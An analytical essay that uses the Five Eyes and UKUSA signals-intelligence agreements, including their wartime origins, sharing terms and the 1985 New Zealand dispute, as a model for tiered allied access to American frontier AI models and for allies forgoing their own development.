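# Five Eyes intelligence sharing as a model for tiered allied access to frontier AI

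## What privileged access to frontier AI would mean

The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership between the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of British and American codebreaking during the Second World War and is based on the UKUSA agreement, which Britain and the United States signed in 1946 and later revised. It focuses mainly on signals intelligence, which agencies obtain by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The five countries share more of it with one another than with any other ally, and in return they integrate their work and follow common security rules.

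A similar inner circle could exist for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American and Chinese companies make nearly all of these models. Under the proposed bargain, an American ally would get early and reliable access to the best American models. In return, it would integrate with the United States, adopt common security rules and not build its own frontier model. The United States Studies Centre, a think tank in Sydney, argued for much of this in mid-2026. It advised Australia not to build frontier models and to press Washington for priority access for trusted allies, or for tiers in which only national security agencies and vetted organisations get the most powerful models.

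The comparison with Five Eyes is weak on reciprocity. The five members exchange intelligence because each collects things the others want. An ally without frontier AI has no model to share in return, so it has to offer something else, such as sites for data centres, critical minerals, or a promise not to compete.

### Kinds of access

"Access" can mean anything from a login to a copy of the model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, distinguishes between governments that want to inspect a model, independent evaluators who test its safety, and security staff who use it to find flaws in their own systems. It also objects to the phrase "trusted partner", the US government's term that year for an organisation allowed early or restricted access. The phrase is a political label that does not specify what the partner can do with the model.

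Most of the world has hosted access, in which the model runs on computers belonging to its developer or a cloud company and the customer sends it requests. An ally can do a great deal this way, from writing software to sorting security alerts, without its own data centre. But the provider can tighten the safeguards or end the service, and the provider's government can order it to. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that an administrative order can remove a hosted model without notice and usually without a contractual remedy, as happened in June 2026. Buying through a large cloud platform did not protect customers then, because the legal duty fell on the model's developer.

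A restricted cyber model is one that a developer offers only to vetted users because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Sometimes it is a more permissive version of a public model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos Preview are examples. An ally's defenders can use such a model to find and patch flaws in the software behind a power grid or a bank before attackers exploit them, and the patches remain even if the model later becomes unavailable. The provider controls who gets access and when. Australia waited two months for Mythos Preview, according to the United States Studies Centre.

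Pre-release testing, in which a government body examines a model before the public can use it, gives an ally knowledge and very little else. How much it learns depends on the depth of its access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a scale for independent evaluators that also fits government testers. With black-box access, the tester sends queries and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access opens up everything, including the training data. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. A tester can warn its own country about what is coming, and it keeps what it has learned even if the developer refuses to show it the next model. RUSI also cautions against treating early access as a sign of status, since pre-release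 results give little indication of what a model adds to a real operation.

Laboratories also keep some models for their own use, and an ally with the right to use them would be ahead of every paying customer. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment asked what a country could do with a lead of two, three or six months "on all the secrets of the world". He thought the effect would be limited while the lead was mainly in hacking, but could be large once faster research and manufacturing let small leads compound. This would also be the easiest kind of access for an ally to lose without noticing, because a laboratory could end it by not mentioning its next internal model.

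Having a model's weights would change an ally's position much more. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model without its developer, adapt it, and use it on secret material without sending that material off-site. The United States could not switch off a copy held in Australia. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so privileged access would mean receiving the weights of a closed one.

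The provider could still withhold corrections, the successor model and the chips to run it on, and a copy of the weights quickly becomes outdated. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average. Its *Data Insights* reported a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability. An ally with the weights of a closed model would start at the frontier, then gradually lose its lead over countries that had downloaded open-weight models for free. Developers also have reason to be reluctant to share weights, since every extra copy is another that a spy could steal.

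An ally with a share in development would contribute money, electricity, chips or researchers, and would get a say in what the project trains. Its people would learn how the work is done and keep that knowledge after a quarrel. But the ally would still depend on the United States, which can restrict access to American chips and coding agents (AI systems that write software largely on their own). Leicht told Reed that even a project run entirely by America's allies would need those chips and, at least at first, those agents.

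### Forgoing and being unable

An ally's promise not to develop its own frontier AI is worth something only if the ally could have developed it. A state that cannot afford to do so gives up nothing, and the United States has little reason to reward its restraint. Australia seems to be such a state, since the United States Studies Centre bases its advice on the prohibitive cost and the country's few natural advantages. Singapore seems to be in a similar position. One of its economic development officials said in November 2026 that the country was not a suitable place to develop frontier models, as 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은* reported. Singapore instead invites foreign AI companies to test their products there. Neither position is a promise, so either country could later decide to develop frontier AI without breaking a commitment.

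The distinction gets harder to draw once countries act together. Leicht guesses that a group of allied democracies could build a competitive frontier model for about $500 billion over four years. He thinks they could afford it but probably won't do it. If he is even roughly right, the useful promise from a mid-sized ally is to stay out of a joint project, since it was never going to build a frontier model alone. Leicht also expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so a state that forgoes building for a few years may no longer be able to afford to change course.

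Any promise would also need a defined scope. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht wants countries to import the best models and keep weaker ones of their own in reserve, and *Against Comparative Advantage* defends national models as an always-on fallback. Neither plan would break a promise that covered only frontier models. But the frontier moves every few months, so a model that breached the promise in spring might fall outside its scope by winter.

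### The cost of a frontier model

The most commonly cited figure is a billion dollars, from a 2024 forecast by Epoch AI that the largest training runs would cost more than that by 2027. This is much too low as a price of entry, because a training run is only the last step in developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

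Spending has since risen well above those sums. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. These totals include the computers that serve customers, so they overstate the cost of developing a model. For 2025, when the two can be separated, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending at $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers. But customers also bring in revenue for the next model, and a new national laboratory would start without that revenue.

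Followers do spend less, because if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor that already knows can skip much of the search. MiniMax, a Chinese company, spent only $141 million on research computing in a year. Anthropic says MiniMax also extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, which is one way to learn from the leader. Denain and Wu looked for signs of these savings in three companies' accounts and found the evidence inconclusive. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined state can always build last year's model. That model would be useful for a lot of government work, but much less reassuring as a defense against an attacker who has this year's.

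### Why national programmes trail

South Korea shows the problem of scale. Its national model project, launched in 2025, aimed at about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. After Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, the government accepted that the competition had changed and announced a separate frontier programme for 2027. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) gives the budget as 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion), most of it for 10,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic now spends about that much on computing in a month. The plan requires Korean companies to match the public money, which would raise the total to about two months of Anthropic's spending. Leicht's guess for an allied project was 3 million chips, though of an older type. The Korean programme's stated rivals are the leading Chinese open models, which are some months behind the leading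 American ones.

In the meantime, Korean developers build on the models they can get. Of the 1,845 models they published on the sharing site Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3% used a Chinese base model, 35.9% an American one, and only 14.9% a Korean one (Lee, 2026, *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*).

Money doesn't explain everything. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it has its own family of open-weight models, Falcon, but it still has no rival to the leaders. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, its chips and much of the hardware expertise remain American, and it had to accept limits on cooperation with China to get them. China has produced far more with much less private investment than the United States. According to Stanford University figures reported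 by 吳 (2026) in *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型*, China's private AI investment in 2025 was $12.4 billion, against $285.9 billion in the United States, yet it produced 35 notable models to America's 59. These investment figures leave out state money, so the comparison overstates how much China achieved for what it spent. Even so, it suggests that accumulated know-how, which a government cannot simply buy, counts for a lot.

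France has the group's strongest company, Mistral, which Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) calls Europe's best answer to the American and Chinese giants. But Mistral is short of computing power. The European Union plans four or five sites with about 100,000 imported chips each, while a single American installation, Colossus 2, has some 550,000. European industry also pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. In December 2026 Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, agreed to work together to secure more computing capacity.

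Some programmes were not meant to reach the frontier, so it would be unfair to count them as failed attempts. Japan's Sakana AI, which used to combine and adapt foreign models, is now developing one from scratch, mainly for manufacturing. Switzerland's Apertus took more than 10 million hours of chip time, which would cost roughly $15 million to $30 million at the commercial rates Denain and Wu assume. Tech Policy Press judges that Apertus traded raw capability for independence from closed providers.

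Two of America's four Five Eyes partners, Canada and Britain, could offer to stop developing their own models in exchange for access. Canada has Cohere, which sells models that businesses can run in-house. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock announced in June 2026 that they would design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Neither effort is close to matching the American leaders, so a promise to stop would sacrifice little today. It would matter more by preventing them from joining other efforts later.

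### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

When a government announces "access" to frontier AI, it can mean a hosted service that any company could buy, or an early look at a model the government may not use.

In return for access, an ally might accept American export conditions, as the United Arab Emirates did. It could also provide computing capacity, adopt security rules at home or promise to forgo certain activities.

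The developer, a government department or the president may decide who gets access, and the criteria may or may not be public. The EU's AI Office can demand to evaluate a model under powers set out in published law. The American executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies voluntary early access to models above a classified threshold, so, as RUSI complains, outsiders cannot see what the threshold is.

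When an ally's access is withdrawn, much depends on how much notice it gets and what it keeps. An ally that used a hosted model keeps only its past results, while one that holds the model's weights still has a working model.

Some countries left out will build their own AI models, even at a poor return. Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, after decades of alliance with the United States, because the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis. Other countries will use models that are freely available. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

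## The UKUSA agreement: what five states share and on what terms

For most of the history of the Five Eyes, outsiders could not have known what its members shared or on what terms. The UKUSA agreement obliged both sides to conceal its existence, and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, did not officially acknowledge it until 2006, according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. Even heads of government could be uninformed. *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* (Kim and Perlin, 2019) quotes David Lange, a former prime minister of New Zealand, who said he learned how deeply his country was involved only by reading a book about it.

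On 24 June 2010 GCHQ and the US National Security Agency (NSA) released UKUSA papers dating from 1940 to 1956, as NSA announced in *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). The British copy of the founding text, The National Archives' *British-US Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1946), became available to readers at Kew the next day. Privacy International and a Yale Law School clinic, Kim and Perlin's organisations, later sued for more recent NSA papers and obtained some dating from 1972 to 2016.

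### Enigma and the agreement of 1943

In 1942 Britain was reading messages that Germany had enciphered on its Enigma machines, and the US Army wanted to be able to do the same. Late that year the War Department began pressing for both the decrypted messages and the means of producing them. *The Army-British COMINT Agreements of 1943* calls the dispute the "Enigma crisis". It ended in May 1943 with a general agreement, and Britain lost its monopoly. (COMINT is communications intelligence, the part of signals intelligence that comes from other people's messages rather than, say, their radar.)

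Under the terms the War Department (1943) recorded, the United States took the main responsibility for reading Japanese army and air force codes, and Britain took the German and Italian ones. Each would give the other everything it learned about finding, intercepting and solving those signals.

German machine ciphers got separate treatment. Duplicating the British operation would have taken many people and increased the risk of Germany finding out, so the main work stayed in Britain. But the British agreed to supply machines to an American team there, which would solve keys independently, and to help with American research into new methods. According to the War Department's cover note, this arrangement would meet the Army's immediate needs and also give Americans the experience required for "achieving independence in this field".

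In return, the Americans accepted British security rules. Commanders had to burn each message after acting on it. They could attack a ship or site revealed by a message only if they had also carried out reconnaissance, so that the enemy would have another explanation for the attack. When security was at stake, the head of the British codebreaking school had the final say over what went to commanders in the field. Britain was already the weaker power, but it could set the rules because it held the secret. In frontier AI, the United States is the stronger power and also holds the secret.

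### What each side must share and what it may withhold

Britain and the United States signed the UKUSA agreement on 5 March 1946. The fullest public version is in NSA's *New UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a revision that NSA and GCHQ had informally agreed to by October 1956. Kim and Perlin say its main text is nearly identical to the original.

The agreement covers six kinds of work on foreign communications: intercepting messages, obtaining documents and equipment, studying patterns of traffic, breaking codes, decrypting and translating, and finding out how foreign states organise their communications. Each country gives the other the products of all six. An appendix requires each to do so "continuously, currently, and without request", and to include raw intercepts and technical material as well as finished reports. Each must also inform the other about its present and planned priorities and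 facilities.

The agreement makes it harder to withhold results than methods. A country can exclude results from the exchange only if the other country agrees to its request. To withhold a method, it only has to notify the other country and describe what it is withholding in what it considers enough detail to convey the significance. Both countries promise to keep such exceptions to an absolute minimum.

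Either country could therefore refuse to explain a new codebreaking technique, but it was still supposed to hand over the messages the technique let it read. On similar terms, an ally would be entitled to a frontier model's output but not necessarily to its weights or training methods. The ally would also be told about models it could not have, including those that laboratories keep for their own use.

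The exchange seems to have been very broad in practice. When NSA's operations staff reviewed it in 1993, they thought listing everything they shared with Britain would take too many hours, and proposed listing the exceptions instead. A 1997 briefing paper for President Clinton described the exchange as unrestricted apart from specifically excluded areas, such as information reserved for Americans. NSA redacted the words that follow, so it is hard to tell how large those areas were.

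Some of the minor clauses would matter more for AI than they did for codebreaking. Each country needs the other's consent before giving the intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially. Either country can give, lend, sell or rent a device to the other, and the recipient may owe royalties on it even if the supplier pays none. Frontier models are commercial products from the start, so an AI agreement would have to cover these matters in much more detail.

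The agreement provides no court or arbitrator. Either country can end it at any time by giving notice, with no minimum period. Its written terms are hardly more secure than those of a contract for hosted access. The agreement has lasted because both governments kept finding it useful and because their two agencies would now be very difficult to separate.

### Second parties and third parties

The agreement defines a third party as anyone outside the United States and the Commonwealth. Neither the United States nor Britain may work with a third party on communications intelligence unless the other agrees. Once the other agrees, it can choose how to proceed and need not disclose its exact channels, but it must share the results with the other. A third party that gives intelligence to the United States is therefore also giving it to Britain, possibly without knowing.

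The agreement did not treat Canada, Australia and New Zealand as third parties, even though they did not sign it. NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), a draft from November of that year, already had a separate heading for these countries, which Britain then called the Dominions. The United States now considers them and Britain second parties. In the 1950s, however, Australia and New Zealand dealt with the United States largely through Britain. Each government had a board that supervised communications intelligence, and the boards controlled who could deal with whom.

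| Country | How the US board could make arrangements with it | Who could approve its readers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Through the British board or with its approval | The British board |
| Canada | Directly, after hearing the British board's views | Either board |
| Australia and New Zealand | Through the British board or with its approval | The British board |
| Third parties | With the British board's agreement | Both boards jointly |

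The appendix on these three countries in NSA's *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955) also states the conditions for taking part. The three gave formal assurances that they would follow the rules on third parties, security and commercial use. They also had to accept "unequivocally" a common rulebook for handling the material, and Britain would keep working with them only as long as they followed it. They received only the technical material that the directors of GCHQ and NSA judged relevant to their tasks. Britain promised to consult the United States before working with any other Commonwealth country.

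Canada had a purely national centre in Ottawa. Australia's Defence Signals Branch in Melbourne was a joint British, Australian and New Zealand organisation, and GCHQ controlled its technical work. GCHQ also had to inform NSA before the branch took on a new task, and NSA decided which tasks it would collaborate on. The exchange on those tasks was meant to be complete, but either agency could withhold material at its discretion in special circumstances. The Americans had no such discretion with the British, at least for finished intelligence.

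According to NSA's announcement, Canada joined in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956. The Five Eyes rests on several agreements rather than a single treaty. A 2016 NSA policy cites the UKUSA agreement together with separate bilateral understandings with each partner. This structure would suit an American government that wanted to vary access to AI by ally, since it could add a country or change one country's terms without renegotiating with the rest.

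### Divided work and shared staff

The agencies divide targets to avoid duplicating work. In the 1950s they exchanged proposals for how to do this. They still exchanged nearly all their raw intercepts, regardless of who had agreed to work on them, so an agency that left a target to its partner had most of the material it would need to take over.

By 1985, much of this division of effort was not set out in any formal document, according to an NSA review that Kim and Perlin describe. It had grown out of personal contact between the staff of the two agencies. The agencies reached an understanding about collection, processing and reporting for each target that interested both. They also held annual management conferences and made frequent visits, some by analysts and some by directors.

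Each country also posts liaison officers and integrees in the other's agency. Liaison officers represent their own country, and in the 1950s they normally had unrestricted access to the parts of the host agency that produced intelligence, except where those parts held material outside the exchange. Integrees are employees of one agency who work inside another and take orders from it.

The two roles did not always stay separate. In an undated assessment, an American liaison officer complained that some British integrees were lobbying on policy for GCHQ's senior officials. The officer also said that a well-placed GCHQ employee had drafted an agreement committing NSA to help GCHQ, and that GCHQ had lobbied hard to put an integree in a post where they could see sensitive operations that NSA did not share, which NSA refused. These are one official's complaints, but they show how a smaller partner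 can gain influence by placing its people in the right offices.

This sharing depends on the countries protecting the material to a common standard. NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946) were the basis for each country's own regulations on communications intelligence. By 1953 the shared rules were explicitly a minimum standard, and each country had to send the other its relevant regulations (NSA, *Principles of Security and Dissemination*, 1953). An AI agreement could do much the same by setting minimum standards for data centres and staff vetting, which each government could then apply through its own laws.

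### One message, from interception to reader

Suppose a foreign navy sends an enciphered radio message in 1957 and a station working for the Defence Signals Branch picks it up. The station is listening because the British, Australian and New Zealand authorities have agreed that the branch should cover this navy, and NSA has agreed to collaborate on the task. The station sends the intercept to the branch in Melbourne on a circuit reserved for this kind of traffic. The branch then passes it to NSA without waiting for a request.

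NSA may already be able to read the cipher. If not, its codebreakers can use technical notes from Melbourne and GCHQ. Once they have the text, a linguist translates it and an analyst writes a report. The report carries a classification and a codeword, which show that special handling rules apply. NSA then sends it to GCHQ, again without a request.

The reader is an official in London whom the British board has approved to receive such reports. She can use this one in her work, but she cannot show it to a French colleague unless both boards approve, or to an oil company unless the Americans consent. GCHQ also needs NSA's consent before it sends the report on to Canada or back to Australia, unless the two agencies already have an understanding. If a British naval commander urgently needs to act on some of the less sensitive material and has no secure line, he can send it in plain language.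 Where possible, he has to word it as an operational order that nobody could trace to an intercepted message.

GCHQ had direct access to NSA computer systems by 1985. Under an NSA directive revised in 2015, staff from the other four Five Eyes states can use an NSA database only if everything in it is marked for release to their country or the system can hide whatever isn't. A British analyst and an American analyst could therefore run the same search and get different results. Foreign staff who work from their own agencies must also register and complete training, and NSA audits their use.

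The marking that causes the most trouble is NOFORN, which bars release to any foreign national. *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022) called for the United States to stop applying it to Five Eyes representatives who work inside American intelligence agencies, where it evidently still kept some material from them.

### An unequal exchange

The United States spends far more on this work than its partners. The Washington Post reported in 2013 that NSA had requested $10.8 billion for that year, when Britain was spending about £2 billion on GCHQ and its two other main intelligence agencies combined. According to a 2012 NSA directive, the partners receive raw intercepts, technical material and reports on shared targets, along with intelligence on events that affect their political, economic, military or security interests.

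The other four states contribute things that the United States could not easily buy or build, most obviously well-placed territory. During the Cold War, Britain had listening stations in places such as Hong Kong and Cyprus, Canada could listen from the Arctic, and Australia hosted the ground station at Pine Gap for American satellites. Caspar Weinberger, a former US defense secretary, said that the United States had neither the opportunity nor the resources to collect all the intelligence it needed alone. The partners also contribute skilled people and, as in 1943, techniques that the Americans lack.

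Some of the work comes close to subcontracting. The 1997 paper for Clinton says that a part of GCHQ, whose identity NSA has redacted, existed only to carry out work that NSA assigned. In 2013 the Guardian reported, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that NSA had paid GCHQ at least £100 million over three years. In one of the documents, GCHQ wrote that it had to pull its weight and be seen to do so. The payments were less than 2% of Britain's spending on its intelligence agencies, so GCHQ hardly needed them to survive, but they gave NSA a say in what GCHQ built and which targets it pursued.

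Sites for data centres are perhaps the closest match to listening stations among the things an ally could offer in return for frontier AI. However, a company can put a data centre in any of several countries with cheap power, while a station that intercepts signals from southern China has to be within range of them.

### Spying on one another

The main text of the UKUSA agreement contains no promise by the five countries not to spy on one another, although many people believe they have made one. Its definition of foreign communications excludes those of the United States and the Commonwealth, but this means only that the duty to exchange intelligence does not extend to them.

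The Snowden documents describe a later understanding that Britain and the United States would not target each other's citizens. It appears in a draft NSA directive from 2005, extracts of which the Guardian published in 2013. According to the draft, each country still reserved the right to target the other's citizens when its national interest required it. The draft also set out how NSA could do this without telling its partner. It is unclear whether NSA ever adopted the draft. Another document shows that in 2007 Britain agreed to let NSA keep and analyse British phone numbers and email addresses that it had collected incidentally. NSA had previously removed them.

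This suggests that an ally using a hosted American model should not rely on even a close partnership to protect its questions. It would need to get that protection in writing or run the model itself.

### Walsh's theory of hierarchy

In *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* (2007), the political scientist James Igoe Walsh notes that a state can cheat an intelligence partner by withholding or distorting what it shares, or by passing on what it receives to someone else. Secrecy makes both hard to detect. Walsh's solution is hierarchy, in which a dominant state directly oversees its partner's intelligence work, so it does not have to take the partner's word for everything. The partner accepts the intrusion because it gets intelligence or money it could not get otherwise.

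His clearest example is West Germany in the early Cold War. He explains in the Oxford Research Group interview *Intelligence Sharing* that Americans saw the country as a valuable source but feared that Soviet spies had penetrated its government and that it might make a deal with Moscow to reunify Germany. The United States addressed these concerns by becoming the dominant partner and paying for most of West Germany's intelligence activities.

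The theory fits Australia and New Zealand in the 1950s quite well. They accepted foreign rules as a condition of taking part, GCHQ controlled the technical work in Melbourne, and NSA decided which tasks mattered to it. Oddly, their direct overseer was Britain, which was itself the junior partner of the United States.

It fits Britain much less well. British and American liaison officers had the same rights on paper, and neither country could exclude its results from the exchange without the other's consent. The American liaison officer complained that GCHQ had people inside NSA who were influencing its decisions. NSA's payments and assigned tasks look hierarchical, but they supplemented a large British agency that had its own targets. Britain had also dictated the security rules in 1943, when it had the better intelligence, so control has depended on what each country needed from the other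 as well as on their relative size.

Walsh's account is mostly about whether the dominant state can trust its partners. Webb reviewed Walsh's later book, *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, for the CIA's journal after WikiLeaks published large numbers of American military and diplomatic documents. Webb suggested that the partners might now consider the United States untrustworthy and share less. Snowden's leak a few years later gave them another reason to question whether they could trust the United States, and they had no comparable power to supervise American security.

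In an AI agreement, the United States would worry about leaks, for example that an ally might let an outsider use a restricted model or fail to protect the model's weights. It could respond as Walsh expects, by inspecting the ally's data centres and vetting the people who work there. The ally would worry that the United States was keeping its best model back, because it could not easily tell whether it had received a weaker one. A promise of access would be worth more to the ally if the United States had to say when it was withholding a model, as the UKUSA agreement requires each side to do for methods.

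### Whether members had to give up their own codebreaking

During the war, one ally sometimes gave up codebreaking in favour of another. In October 1942 the US Navy and the British Admiralty agreed how to divide work on Japanese naval codes. Under *Appendix G. U. S. Navy Department Agreement with the Admiralty*, the British would abandon naval codebreaking at Kilindini, their base in Kenya. They would keep only a unit that read messages using solutions from elsewhere and passed on any further solutions it found.

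Australia's experience that year was worse. Commander Eric Nave had built up a small codebreaking bureau in Melbourne, staffed by servicemen and academics. A US Navy unit that had escaped from the Philippines moved into the same building. The unit's commander, Rudolph Fabian, accepted Australian intercepts but would not share what he learned from them, according to Ian Pfennigwerth's *No Contest! The US Navy Destroys Australia's Special Intelligence Bureau*, published by Military History and Heritage Victoria. Fabian took Nave's best staff and then persuaded his superiors that Nave had to go. The Australian government accepted this on American advice.

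Pfennigwerth, who wrote a book about Nave, is plainly on his side. Even so, it is hard to see what the Allies gained by removing Nave, who was still contributing ideas on the main Japanese naval code the day before. He moved to another codebreaking organisation, which served General MacArthur and drew heavily on the Australian army and air force, so some Australian codebreaking continued. In 1943 the US Navy relieved Fabian of his command, and cooperation improved immediately.

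The UKUSA agreement's appendix on codebreaking, as NSA released it, rejects one-sided responsibility for major tasks as "undesirable and impracticable as a main principle". The appendix on wartime cooperation requires the two agencies to respect each country's freedom to establish its own organisation and to work on anything relevant to its interests, even while they plan to divide tasks and merge some units. These protections belonged to Britain and the United States, and Australia had much less freedom to choose its tasks. But the terms for Australia and New Zealand assume that the Melbourne centre will continue to collect and analyse intelligence, and do not require it to stop in return for American reports.

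The agreement also sets no quota for what each country must produce. It requires each to hand over what it has, which would mean little if a partner closed its agency and relied on the others. The pressure to keep contributing came from the relationship itself, as GCHQ's remark about pulling its weight suggests.

A promise to forgo frontier AI would therefore depart from UKUSA and be closer to what Britain accepted at Kilindini in 1942. Under UKUSA, Britain's own codebreaking gave it something to trade, and it would still have had GCHQ if the United States had ended the exchange. An ally that gave up building frontier models would have no such fallback if it lost access.

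## Disputes among members: New Zealand's nuclear ban and Huawei equipment

The UKUSA agreement has no procedure for a member that follows the intelligence rules but disagrees with its partners about something else. New Zealand was in this position in 1985, when it turned away an American warship under its policy against nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. The United States reduced military and intelligence cooperation in response, and did not restore full intelligence sharing until 2009. The later dispute over Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, was closer to the agreement's subject, because the members disagreed about how secure their networks had to be.

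### The refusal of the USS Buchanan

New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), was seven years old in 1985. It had dealt directly with NSA only since 1980, according to Filer's *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* (2019), which relies partly on an unpublished history by Colin Hanson, the bureau's first director.

David Lange's Labour Party won the 1984 election after promising to make New Zealand nuclear-free. The United States would neither confirm nor deny that a given warship carried nuclear weapons, so New Zealand could not check whether a visit broke its ban. Late that year the United States asked to send the USS Buchanan, an old destroyer that probably carried no nuclear weapons. American officials thought it might attract little attention, according to NZHistory, a New Zealand history site, while Lange hoped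 they would offer a less ambiguous ship. They didn't, and his government refused the visit on 4 February 1985.

In a memo to President Reagan on 21 February 1985, now in the Reagan Library's *ANZUS* file, US Secretary of State George Shultz wrote that he did not expect retaliation to change New Zealand's policy. But he thought retaliation would send "a substantial signal" to countries where the United States needed military cooperation more. He also wanted to leave room for New Zealand to come back, and to avoid upsetting Australia. Four days later, the White House's *United States Policy Toward the New Zealand Government* (1985) ruled out economic sanctions. It announced cuts to military and other ties connected with ANZUS, the 1951 security treaty between the United States, New Zealand and Australia. The cuts would last until New Zealand changed its policy.

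Most military cooperation stopped. The Pentagon cancelled joint exercises, postponed official visits indefinitely and left exchange posts empty as tours ended. That December, according to a press report in the newspaper archive Papers Past, a US defence official said the United States did not need New Zealand's four-frigate navy or its ports, but wanted to remind allies that "a treaty is a treaty".

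### What happened to the intelligence

The same press report said that Washington had halted intelligence sharing with New Zealand in February. Sir Ewan Jamieson, New Zealand's chief of defence staff at the time, also described the flow of American intelligence as "terminated". But according to Time's *Diplomacy*, an American official had told Lange of a "drastic scaling down" of military cooperation, and the listed cuts included only some intelligence sharing.

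In *Secret Power*, the New Zealand journalist Nicky Hager (1996) argued that the cut had not happened. Drawing on anonymous interviews with more than 50 people who had worked in intelligence and related fields, he found that intelligence from American military sources fell considerably but that most of the rest kept coming. The GCSB's liaison officer at NSA stayed in his post, largely unaffected, while American officials froze out other New Zealand diplomats in Washington. Communications staff in Wellington noticed that incoming reports no longer carried codes showing their origin and destination. Hager thinks Washington removed the codes so that nobody in New Zealand could use an American report as proof that the country had got away with its ban. The codes reappeared once the public debate had cooled.

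Hager also found that an NSA employee, Glen Singleton, ran policy and planning inside the GCSB from 1984 to 1987. Lange did not know.

Hanson remembered a much greater threat, writing that powerful people in Washington wanted to cut all intelligence ties and that his agency came close to unravelling. He partly credited its survival to Lincoln Faurer, the head of NSA, who argued against damaging the five-nation arrangement. Even so, Filer concludes that the United States significantly reduced New Zealand's access. He cites research by Alexandra Neems, whose sources said that NSA asked the other members to leave American material out of what they gave New Zealand. That would have stopped New Zealand from getting the material through London or Canberra. The GCSB also lost its place at an allied conference on signals intelligence in the Far East.

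The best contemporary evidence is the GCSB's top secret annual report for 1985–86, which was found among Lange's private papers after his death. The NZ Herald reported that the flow of American reports had dropped, but the total volume of overseas reports had risen 33% in a year. Hanson described relations with the Americans as "a mixed state of official cautiousness and private cordiality". Much of the bureau's work was translating and analysing other agencies' intercepts, and most of the raw traffic it used still came from GCHQ and NSA, according to press coverage quoted in *New Zealand Espionage History* (Schneier, 2006). When French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland in July 1985, five months after the supposed cut-off, the GCSB asked both agencies to monitor certain Paris telephone addresses.

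Hager therefore seems right that the exchange continued but wrong that nothing was cut. In October 1985 the National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on the New Zealand Port Access Issue* (1985) kept the "adjustments" to intelligence cooperation in place. According to a 2010 US embassy cable, New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes but had less access to certain types of intelligence. Neither document specifies the types, and the US government has redacted parts of Shultz's memo that might have.

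The number of reports is a poor measure of what New Zealand lost, because some were of little use to it. Hager writes that the reports New Zealand received in early 1985 included a weekly list of all the Libyan students in Britain. Both main witnesses also had a stake in the story. Hanson had built the agency whose rescue he described, and Hager wanted New Zealand to leave the alliance. In *The Phantom Eye*, Battersby and Ball (2023) consider Hager unrivalled at finding information but think his disapproval of the Five Eyes heavily influences his analysis.

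The US ambassador, Paul Cleveland, also hinted that the United States might go further than withholding intelligence and spy on New Zealand. Over lunch in March 1986, he told the New Zealand minister David Caygill that the five countries had not spied on one another, but that the United States would not be able to trust New Zealand if it went ahead with its policies. Caygill concluded that American agencies might start collecting intelligence against New Zealand, and Lange's chief of staff drew much the same conclusion from his own lunch with Cleveland. New Zealand still put its ban into law the following year.

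### Why the cut-off was only partial

The United States could do without New Zealand's frigates, but it had more reason to keep working with the GCSB. In 1985–86 the bureau's station at Tangimoana intercepted 165,174 messages from French, Soviet, Japanese, Argentine and other targets. Some of these countries mattered little to New Zealand, and the GCSB continued to share what it collected. New Zealand had also helped Britain during the 1982 Falklands War by monitoring Argentine naval communications.

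This may be only part of the explanation. Battersby and Ball doubt that New Zealand could collect much in the 1950s that its partners could not, and they think its contribution became substantial only in the 1980s and 1990s. As Hanson reported it, Faurer's argument was about the whole five-nation arrangement. Removing one country from such an integrated system would have disrupted the others too, and Shultz did not expect the penalty to work.

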